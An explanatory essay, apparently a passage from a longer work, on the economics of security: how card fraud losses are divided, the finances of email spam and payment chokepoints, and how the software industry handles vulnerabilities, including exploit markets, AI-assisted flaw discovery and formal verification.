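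The growth of online shopping could produce the same pattern without any change in incentives. Card-not-present purchases rose from 9.6 percent of debit transactions in 2009 to 34.4 percent in 2023, when they made up almost half of the value. These purchases have more fraud than in-person ones, and merchants bear 65.1 percent of the resulting losses. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the rise in merchants' overall share of losses to this growth, and notes that their share of card-not-present losses fell slightly after 2011. Thieves also moved online as chip cards made counterfeiting harder. Card networks reinforced that change in 2015 by making shops without chip terminals pay for some fraud.

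Comparing networks does not settle the matter either, because most of the gap in their fraud rates seems to come from where people use the cards. Fraud was 17.9 basis points on networks that traditionally relied on signatures, where merchants bore 64.4 percent of the losses. It was 6.7 basis points on networks that traditionally relied on PINs, where issuers bore the largest share. This difference is consistent with Anderson's argument, but the signature networks also handle most online purchases. Dividing card-not-present fraud by card-not-present spending gives a rate of between 20 and 25 basis points on both types of network. The calculation is rough because the fraud figures cover only large issuers, while the spending figures cover all issuers.

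The cardholders' share is harder to explain. Part of it comes from prepaid cards, which lost 312.6 basis points to fraud, with cardholders bearing over half. But cardholders also bore about 14 percent of the losses on ordinary debit cards on the signature networks, which is surprising given American refund rules. Perhaps customers report some fraud too late or not at all, or banks reject their claims.

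Issuers still try to prevent fraud, and in 2023 they spent 2.8 cents per transaction on prevention, more than in 2011. They lost 2.4 cents per transaction to fraud themselves, while all parties together lost 8.6 cents. Issuers may be spending a sensible amount given their own losses but too little given everyone's. The data cannot confirm this because they do not measure how much fraud another cent of prevention would have stopped. Weak incentives and the growth of online buying may also have combined to increase fraud, if banks left online payments less secure because merchants were paying for it.

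Moore compares crimes by who usually pays for them. In 2023, Americans told the FBI they had lost $628 million to crimes for which banks or other intermediaries usually pay, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which intermediaries usually do not, such as investment scams and fake invoices. (Britain now makes banks refund some of these payments.) The first group had more complaints, about 383,000 compared with 300,000. Moore concludes that intermediaries control fraud well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals have moved to scams where intermediaries don't have to pay.

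The comparison is seriously flawed because people whose bank refunds them have little reason to complain to the FBI. The $628 million includes only $174 million of card and cheque fraud, while the Nilson Report's figures imply about $14 billion of fraud on American cards in 2024. The trend may be more informative. Between 2021 and 2023, reported losses fell by almost a third in the first group and rose by more than 70 percent in the second, but much of that rise came from investment scams, which may have grown for other reasons.

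### Why the arrangement lasts

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard write the rules that divide fraud losses, and shops can hardly refuse their cards. A rival network with fairer rules would struggle to get started, because customers want a card that most shops accept, and shops want to accept the cards that most customers carry. Moore and Anderson add that competition between networks can make things worse for shops, because banks attract cardholders with rewards and recover the cost by charging shops higher fees.

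Merchants pass on losses of 8.8 basis points in their prices, or about nine cents on a $100 purchase. People who pay cash help cover these losses too. Few customers would notice such a small amount, and no shopper has enough at stake to campaign for better card security.

Issuers recover their losses through the interchange fee, which the shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank on each purchase. American rules cap this fee for most debit cards from large banks at 21 cents plus 5 basis points of the purchase, with an extra cent for banks that meet fraud-prevention standards. According to the Federal Reserve, issuers handling 99.2 percent of these transactions had processing costs and fraud losses that together fell within the basic cap. This makes fraud easier for banks to tolerate, but they still have a reason to prevent it, because the cap does not rise with a bank's own fraud and each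 bank keeps the money it saves by reducing its losses.

The networks can defend their rules with Moore's own principle of the least-cost avoider. An online shop sees the order and the delivery address and decides how many checks a customer must pass before paying. If banks always bore the loss, the shop could keep the profit from risky orders while the banks covered the fraud. Issuers do bear the largest share, 49.3 percent, of losses from lost and stolen cards, which a shop may have little chance of detecting.

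The networks also require merchants to meet a data security standard, and they hold merchants who fail it liable for fraud. Merchants complain that the standard is expensive and that its real purpose is to move losses from banks to merchants, since a merchant can lose its accreditation retrospectively after a fraud. Moore and Anderson wrote in 2011 that researchers still needed to test this complaint. No one had tested the opposite worry either, that cardholders grow careless because they expect a refund.

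The least-cost avoider is harder to identify in online purchases than it was with cash machines. A cash machine customer in 1990 could do almost nothing about a fault or a thief inside the bank. In an online purchase, the shop knows the order and the bank knows how the customer usually spends, so each can stop some frauds that the other would miss. A rule that puts the whole loss on one of them weakens the other's incentive to prevent fraud.

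## The case that attackers' costs set the level of loss: email spam

Another explanation starts from the attacker's finances rather than the defender's, which were the basis of the arguments about efficiency and liability. On this view, people keep up an abuse for as long as it earns more than it costs, so defenders who block attacks without changing the attackers' earnings or costs can contain the abuse but will never end it. The computer scientist Stefan Savage recalled in a publication of USENIX, an association for computing researchers, that a book about the drug war had helped suggest this approach. Governments had tried to cut the supply of drugs without understanding how the trade made money, and Savage thought security researchers understood online crime just as poorly.

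Spam is a good test of the idea because researchers have seen the business from the inside.

### What a spammer earns

In 2008 a botnet called Storm was sending large amounts of spam. Its operators' servers passed message templates and address lists to intermediary machines, which passed them on to the infected computers that sent the spam. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues ran eight of the intermediaries and replaced the links in the messages with links to their own websites. One site copied the online pharmacy that Storm advertised, down to the shopping cart, but returned an error when a visitor tried to check out. The researchers added almost no spam, since Storm would have sent the same messages with more dangerous links.

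Over 26 days, Storm tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages through these machines, and receiving mail servers accepted about 82.7 million. The site had 10,522 visits from real people, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages Storm tried to send. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 percent of Storm's network. At that share, the whole campaign would have brought in about $9,500 per active day, or $3.5 million a year if it never stopped. An IBM employee had been widely quoted as saying that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". The researchers warned against applying their rate to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the result by a third either way, and they could not check that the buyers would have completed the payment.

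Even so, the margin was thin. The campaign earned $7.86 per million messages. Spammers usually advertise for a separate business that runs the shop, and if the two split the money equally, the spammer got $3.93. Paying someone else to send a million messages cost just under $80, about 20 times as much. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, from computers that cost them very little. Storm also used spam to infect new computers. In two other campaigns, totalling about 124 million messages, 541 people ran a harmless program that the researchers had substituted for Storm's own. Scaled up, that implied between 3,500 and 8,500 newly infected machines a day.

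### Why the harm exceeds the takings

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm to other people for each dollar of revenue. Both figures are rough, and *Show Me the Money* (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues) described knowledge of the trade's orders, customers and prices as "poor at best". But even if revenue were five times as high and the cost half as large, the ratio would still be ten to one, without counting costs outside the United States.

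The Storm figures help explain the imbalance. At the $14.50 an hour that Herley used for users' time, the campaign's entire revenue was worth 188 hours of that time. Recipients would have lost that many hours if they had spent one second on one in every 122 messages that mail servers accepted. A spammer needs only a few buyers among millions of people and has no reason to avoid wasting everyone else's time.

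Paying spammers $200 million a year to stop would cost the public far less than spam does, but the offer would attract new spammers.

### How filters produced a truce

Most email users no longer see much of this. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's address lists. Of every million pharmacy messages sent to those accounts, about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about 1,300. Blocklists, shared lists of machines known to send spam, also worked quickly. One popular list included 81 percent of the infected computers that reported back on their deliveries. Machines that were not on the list when a campaign started but were added later typically took an hour and a half to be listed.

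Filtering on this scale did not end spam because sending more was so cheap. A spammer makes money on each extra message if

*(chance of a sale) × (profit per sale) > (cost of sending one message)*.

A filter that stops half of a spammer's messages halves the expected revenue from each message sent. If that revenue still exceeds the cost of sending the message, the spammer can send twice as many and earn as much as before. Spammers responded to blocklists by moving to botnets, whose infected computers had no record of sending spam, and to filters that read the text by varying the wording of every message. By 2008, they were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day. Researchers also found many small mail domains that were easier targets than Gmail and seemed to have no effective protection.

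The result was fairly stable. Email providers paid for the filters and extra servers because users would have left a provider that let everything through. Users got a tolerable inbox but lost the occasional wanted message to the junk folder, and spammers kept sending. Rao and Reiley point out that their $20 billion cost estimate would be much higher without firms' spending on anti-spam technology, so users see little spam partly because firms pay to block it.

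### Why a fee per message failed

If spam depends on nearly free sending, a small charge ought to stop it. A fee of one hundredth of a cent per message would be $100 per million, about 25 times the $3.93 a Storm-style spammer might have kept. Someone who sent 50 personal emails a day would pay less than $2 a year. In January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that the world would solve spam within two years, partly by making senders pay.

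Spammers sent email through botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers, so a charge for sending email would have been billed to the owners of those computers. Some proposals replaced the charge with a time-consuming puzzle for the sender's computer to solve, but infected computers can solve puzzles too. A puzzle hard enough to slow down a botnet would also have slowed down charities and mailing lists.

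Nobody could collect the fee either. Email has no central operator, and billing for a hundredth of a cent can easily cost more than the fee. A provider that refused unpaid mail before other providers did would have lost messages its users wanted, so each had a reason to wait for the others, the same problem that delayed chip cards. AOL and Yahoo backed a voluntary scheme in 2006, in which approved bulk senders paid roughly a quarter of a cent or more per message for assured delivery. Spammers didn't join, so they paid nothing, and the company behind the scheme closed in 2011.

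### A law and a disconnection

The CAN-SPAM Act, an American law in force since January 2004, was meant to raise spammers' costs through penalties. It banned false sender information and required commercial senders to include a postal address and a way to opt out, but it did not require them to ask permission first. Firms that were easy to find had good reason to comply. Botnet operators who were abroad or hard to identify had little to fear from even a large fine, because they were unlikely to have to pay it. The law may have restrained ordinary marketers, but the 120 billion daily messages came four years after it took effect.

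Disconnecting McColo, a hosting company in California, had a far larger effect, but only briefly. Several of the biggest botnets kept their control servers there. In November 2008, the firms that linked McColo to the internet cut it off, and worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight. By the following spring, spam was back to about its previous level, because the infected computers had stayed infected and the botnets' operators needed only new control servers.

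The effects of action against fake accounts, which spammers use on social networks and webmail, have faded even faster. Twitter once suspended millions of them after researchers bought samples from 27 sellers and learned to recognise the rest. Immediately afterwards, 90 percent of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later only 50 percent were. Google (2015) reported that it had made its own accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market by studying how sellers registered them in bulk. The price is a direct measure of attackers' costs, but the increase does not show how much abuse it prevented.

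### The banks behind the sales

Nearly all Western customers who bought pills from spammers paid by card, so the sellers needed accounts with banks that accept card payments for merchants. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier study, published in 2011, in which some of the same researchers made 76 purchases from sites advertised in spam to identify these banks. Just three banks handled the payments for sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam they examined.

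These accounts were also hard to replace. A seller who loses a web address can get another within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks also commonly held back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller who lost the account was likely to lose that money, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

Brand owners soon put the idea into practice. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the seller's bank and could fine the bank if it didn't act. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes, 25 for pharmaceuticals and 15 for counterfeit software, over about two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. Nearly every account named in a complaint disappeared within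 30 days.

Accounts also close for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened next with and without a complaint.

| Next purchase after an account went out of use | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
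| No later purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

*Number of merchant accounts, from the data of McCoy and colleagues.*

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but in these figures they did not drive pharmacies out of business at a higher rate. The share of software sellers with no later successful purchase doubled, but that is 6 accounts out of 16, and some sellers may have learned to refuse the researchers' orders. The better evidence on software comes from the sellers. From November 2011, one large software maker pursued all the programmes and every new account they opened. That month a programme called OEMPay told its spammers to stop sending customers because its bank had stopped working. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the software programmes had closed, but two of them had kept their banks by dropping the complaining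 firm's products and selling counterfeits of other brands.

Pharmacies had more money and faced less thorough pressure, and they adapted. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions to give brand owners less to complain about. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. When the study began, about 90 percent of pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code, but by its last two months about 70 percent carried a wrong one. Sellers also tried to keep out test buyers by telephoning new customers or asking for photo identification. One spammer complained that only about 10 percent of orders were now going through. Like the shop's strict fraud rule, the sellers' checks turned away paying customers along with investigators.

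The study ended in 2012, less than a year after the software campaign began, so it cannot show whether the gains lasted for years. It also measured accounts and purchases, not the amount of spam. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that pressure on payments could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee, which suggests that the method works against more than sellers of pills and software.

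This episode also supports the argument about who bears the losses. The card networks could have fined these banks earlier, which would have helped people who received spam, but those people had no standing to complain under the networks' rules. The pressure came from companies losing sales to counterfeits, and any relief for email users was a side effect.

### Sender rules since 2024

Large email providers have since acted as a chokepoint themselves. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send for it, adds a digital signature to each message, and tells receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Google applies the full rules to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must also offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep spam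 complaints below 0.3 percent. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025.

Google said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 percent. This does not mean that spam fell by 65 percent, because many of the missing messages may have come from legitimate firms that fixed their settings, and a spammer can buy a domain for a few dollars and authenticate it correctly. The rules make it harder to pose as someone else's domain, and they give filters a reliable name to link to a bad reputation. The security company Kaspersky classed a little under half of the world's email as spam in both 2024 and 2025, down from more than 80 percent in 2010, but most of that fall came before the new rules.

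The security firm Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI wrote about half of the spam the firm detected in April 2025. The estimate depends on software that guesses whether AI wrote a text. The share was about 14 percent for emails that impersonate a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

Storm's finances suggest that cheaper writing matters little for mass advertising, because one template already served millions of messages. If better wording had doubled Storm's sales, the spammer's share would have risen from $3.93 to $7.86 per million messages, still a tenth of the price of hiring someone to deliver them. AI could make more difference to frauds that need a personal message and a long exchange with each victim, because the criminal's own time is a large part of their cost.

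### What makes a chokepoint last

An example with invented numbers shows why some of these measures lost their effect and others did more damage. Suppose a seller makes $5,000 a day while it can take card payments, and each new bank account costs $100,000, mostly money the old bank keeps. If accounts last a year, the expense is small compared with the seller's earnings. If defenders close each account after 30 days, the seller clears $50,000 and then has to wait weeks for the next account. If they close it in under 20 days, the seller loses money and should quit. If defenders instead target the seller's web address, which costs $5 to replace, they would have to close each new address within about 90 seconds to make the business unprofitable.

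Shutting down the few suppliers that attackers all depend on has a lasting effect only if those suppliers are slow or expensive to replace, compared with how quickly defenders can find and close the replacements. When the host McColo was shut down, its customers recovered within months because other hosts could do the same job. Test purchases helped defenders because spending a few tens of dollars could expose an account worth far more to the seller.

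Attackers must also have no good substitute. Software sellers who lost their card accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success because too few buyers would follow them, though that could change as buyers' habits change. Somebody with authority over the chokepoint must also keep using that authority. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises sellers' costs, but that driving them out takes relentless pursuit of each programme. The software maker was willing to pay for that pursuit because it expected to gain. If it had stopped, sellers could have started looking for banks again.

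Pressure on payment processing does not work against attackers who sell nothing. Storm's operators needed no bank for their recruitment messages, because each success gave them another computer. State-sponsored groups with a budget and people who want to do harm for its own sake are also unaffected. Making attacks more expensive may still deter these attackers, but defenders cannot use sales to work out how expensive attacks must become.

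## How the software industry lives with vulnerabilities

Software makers sell programs they know contain flaws and repair some of the flaws after release. Customers know this and buy the programs anyway. Thieves and intelligence agencies exploit some of the flaws.

### Why flawed software sells

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof imagined a town with 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good cars worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who might get either will pay about $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only the lemons stay on the market, so the price falls to about $1,000.

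Anderson and Moore argue that software is a market of this kind. A buyer can compare two programs' features and prices but cannot count the flaws in their code, and often the maker cannot either. Suppose two firms each sell an accounting program to 10,000 customers, and one spends an extra $1 million on testing. It has to charge $100 more per copy to recover the money, but customers can see only the higher price, not the benefit of the testing.

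Certificates of quality may not help, because a dubious firm has more to gain from one than a reputable firm does. Anderson and Moore cite research by Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those certified by one large vendor.

Makers also have a reason to hurry. People choose the operating system that runs the most programs, and developers write programs for the system with the most users, so an early lead tends to grow. Anderson's *Economics* calls it rational for a firm in such a race to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Security would also make work harder for the outside developers the firm needs to attract. Microsoft did this through the 1990s. In the early 2000s, when it dominated the market and security problems were annoying its customers, Bill Gates halted development until the engineers had taken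 a course in secure coding. Later versions of Windows had fewer exploitable flaws, which suggests that Microsoft could have made the earlier ones safer.

Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage or cap it at roughly the price of the product, so the company using the software tends to pay for a break-in. In 2017, attackers entered the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. A fix had been available for two months, but Equifax had not installed it everywhere. Surnow's *Who Pays?* puts Equifax's legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million. It seems fair that Equifax paid, since it was careless, but Surnow finds no clear American precedent for making a careless software maker pay.

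### Deadlines, patches and scores

Someone who finds a flaw in another firm's program can publish it at once, which informs attackers as well as users. The finder can instead tell the maker privately, but then the maker may do nothing. The usual compromise is a deadline. Under the convention described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder publishes the details after 90 days or, if the maker issues a fix within that time, about 45 days after the fix. There is some evidence that the threat of publication works. Ashish Arora and colleagues found that makers responded faster when a flaw was public, although attacks rose at first.

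Software makers release many of their fixes, called patches, on a schedule so that customers can plan when to install them. Microsoft has released patches on the second Tuesday of each month since 2003. Most publicly known flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international catalogue, and a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over the internet, without a password or any mistake by the victim, and gain wide control. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.

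CVSS scores measure how serious a flaw is but are a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit it. Companies therefore also use lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, such as the one the American cybersecurity agency CISA has kept since 2021. VulnCheck, a company that keeps a longer list, identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). By its calculation, that was 1.4 percent of the number of CVEs.

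A company with a thousand unpatched flaws can therefore fix the few that attackers are using and leave the others for months. Surnow explains that this approach used to be tolerable because zero-days, flaws for which the maker has not yet issued a fix, were relatively rare, and attackers usually took a long time to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

That delay is shrinking, though estimates vary widely. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the company's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 reported that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws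 on CISA's list.

Heaton's figure is high partly because CISA started its list in 2021 and added many older flaws. But the same data help to reconcile the estimates. CISA listed about 23 percent of the flaws within a week of their publication and 47 percent more than a year after it. Attackers exploit some new flaws almost immediately, but also go back to old ones because many people never install the fix.

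### Two markets for flaws

A person who finds a serious flaw can often sell it. Many software makers pay outsiders to report flaws to them, through rewards called bug bounties. Apple offered up to $1 million in 2019 and doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that can take the total above $5 million. The finder gets legal income and public credit, and the maker can fix the flaw before criminals use it.

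Brokers who supply governments can pay more. In 2024 one of them, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a tool that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. In August 2025 Advanced Security Solutions, a new firm in the United Arab Emirates, advertised up to $20 million for a way to break into any smartphone by text message. These are advertised maximums, and actual sales are secret. Brokers often pay in instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw, so the seller has a reason to keep it secret.

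A government that buys a flaw in a phone can read a suspect's or a rival's messages for as long as the flaw stays open. Everyone else who uses the same phone stays exposed too, and the buyer does not bear the harm to them. *Economics* describes a model by Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia of an agency that both defends its country's computers and attacks other countries'. In the model, the agency stockpiles flaws if it can ignore the harm to others.

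Stockpiling vulnerabilities can do great harm, because stockpiles leak. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published Windows attack tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry worm used one of them to disrupt about a third of England's health service trusts. In October 2025, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of hacking tools made for the United States and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker.

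Some brokers work for defenders. The Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories* page says the firm buys flaws and reports them to the software makers. It gives its customers filters that block attacks until the patch arrives. Anderson and Moore mention an early worry that a firm selling such protection may gain if the details leak to attackers.

Paying for flaws can also encourage people to create them. *Economics* reports that in 2012 a volunteer deliberately added vulnerable code to WebKit, which many phone browsers use, presumably hoping to sell the flaw later.

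Exploit prices give buyers some of the information that a lemons market lacks, since a phone that costs millions of dollars to break into is probably well made. But a high price may also mean that many governments want to break into it. Few ordinary business programs have a published exploit price.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

Bounties and patches make software safer in the long run only if they reduce the number of flaws that attackers can still find. The security engineer Eric Rescorla doubted that they did. His 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* examined public records of flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear evidence that people discovered fewer flaws as the systems aged.

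Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and defenders find and fix 50 in a year. An attacker who already knows one flaw, picked at random, has a 5 percent chance of seeing it fixed. An attacker who can use any flaw still has 950 left. Attackers can also learn from each patch where the flaw was and use it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Rescorla concluded that searching for flaws and publishing them might not be worthwhile.

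In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether fewer flaws were left to find over time in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. They traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, back to the version in which each first appeared. The code already contained 87 of them when the study began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, which was strong statistical evidence that fewer remained. The decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

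OpenBSD is a favourable case because 61 percent of its code at the end of the study was unchanged from the start. Software that changes faster will gain new flaws faster. Reports of flaws can also fall because fewer people are looking for them.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. A private group had built or acquired the exploits between 2002 and 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart estimated that such an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. The group typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

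In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile. A government that kept 100 flaws secret would expect makers to learn of about six from someone else within the year. This supports stockpiling, because telling the makers about all 100 would seldom deprive another attacker of one. But Ablon and Bogart could count only public discoveries, not flaws that a rival agency had also found and kept secret, so 5.7 percent is best read as a minimum for this collection.

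Rescorla was probably right that fixing one flaw at a time made little difference to a large commercial program in 2004. The OpenBSD result shows that a project can reduce the number of flaws left in its code if it adds new code carefully and people keep searching. The data in all three studies come from a time when skilled people were scarce and searched by hand.

### AI discovery and the queue for fixes

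In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Firefox has had a bug bounty programme for two decades, so earlier searches had evidently missed many flaws.

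Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone may use their code, and the people who look after it, called maintainers, are often volunteers. Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws it finds. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) recorded the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
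| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

*Flaws found by Claude models in open-source software.*

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number waiting for one tripled to 4,458. Some of these may never need a fix, because 3,225 of the November reports were sent without an outside check and may include false alarms. Even more possible flaws were still waiting for outside review. Claude had produced 37,966 by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real.

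Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-written reports from other people. Such reports led the volunteers behind curl, a data transfer tool built into a wide range of devices, to stop paying bounties in January 2026.

Companies patched their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is because these firms were repairing software they owned, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This is another externality, because thousands of firms rely on the volunteers' code and few of them pay for its upkeep.

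Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts that the flaws are as serious as the early announcements suggested. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Of five flaws that Mythos reported in curl, one was a real vulnerability. In Anthropic's records, Claude rated 91.5 percent of one group of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The total number of flaws is so large that many would still be serious even if only half deserved those ratings.

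Garrity also found 18 cases in which a flaw had been fixed before Anthropic reported it. In one, described by VulnCheck in June, another security firm, AISLE, had found the flaw and supplied the fix. These cases do not give a yearly rate to compare with RAND's 5.7 percent. But if many people search the same code with similar models, they will probably find the same flaws more often than scattered researchers did in 2016. A secret stockpile would then lose its value sooner, and reporting a flaw would more often take it away from an attacker, so Rescorla's argument would be weaker than it was in 2004.

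So far, the attack figures do not show that criminals have gained more from AI than defenders have. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3 percent, and on one of the 126 published CVEs from Project Glasswing. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 saw AI in 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). These figures may miss many cases, because criminals who find a flaw with AI have no reason to tell anyone how they found it.

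### If fixes became cheap

Vulnerabilities are already easy to find, and AI models are starting to write patches as well, but someone still has to install each patch. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use is 87 days. If organisations patch at a steady pace with that median, about 95 percent of vulnerable systems are still unpatched a week after the fix appears. By Rapid7's count, most exploitation has begun by then.

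A faster supply of patches can leave users with more unpatched flaws for a while. Suppose a hospital receives 20 patches a month and takes three months on average to install each one. At any moment, it has 60 published flaws still open. If software makers start issuing 100 patches a month and the hospital's average delay stays the same, it will have 300. To get back to 60, it would have to cut the delay to 18 days. A fivefold increase is plausible, since Anthropic noted in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

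A hospital may have good reasons to delay installing a patch. The patch can break other software, and some equipment has to be switched off during installation. The people responsible get the blame if a scanner stops working, while an attack may never come. But WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and the Equifax attackers also used a published flaw, so better patches would not have helped in either case.

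If fixes were cheap, the software industry could nearly stop tolerating vulnerabilities in products whose makers control installation. Firefox updates itself on most computers, and the operator of an online service can repair it for all users at once. For hospitals, factories and home routers, cheap fixes would mainly show how few people install them.

### Proof instead of patching

A more ambitious idea is to show that a program is free of these flaws before anyone installs it. Testing tries a program on only some inputs, while formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that the program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Until recently this was too expensive for nearly all software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

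Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by feeding it unusual inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is more than any person could read. No one needs to read them, because, as Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and some libraries needed repairs before it could prove anything about them.

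One of the properties was that a test program built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors are among the most common serious flaws and account for many of those Anthropic has published. But the proof covers only single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, not every program that might use the library.

A proof also covers only what the specification states. One of the most serious flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a website, and so pose as a bank. A proof that the library never misuses memory would not catch this, because the library can accept a forged certificate without misusing memory. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to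 produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, argues that proof could replace the race to patch. That now looks realistic for memory errors in new code. Proof could also ease the lemons problem, because a buyer can rerun the check without trusting the maker. The buyer would still need to know whether the specification covers the right things. Proofs also don't protect old copies already in use until their owners install the verified version, as with any other update.

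### Law in Europe and the United States

The European Union regulates software security rather than leaving it to the market. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reporting rule also applies to products already on the market.

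The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers must then release products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and supply free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where practical, updates must install automatically unless the user turns this off, which addresses the failure to install patches. A maker that breaks the main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Volunteers who write free software outside any business are exempt.

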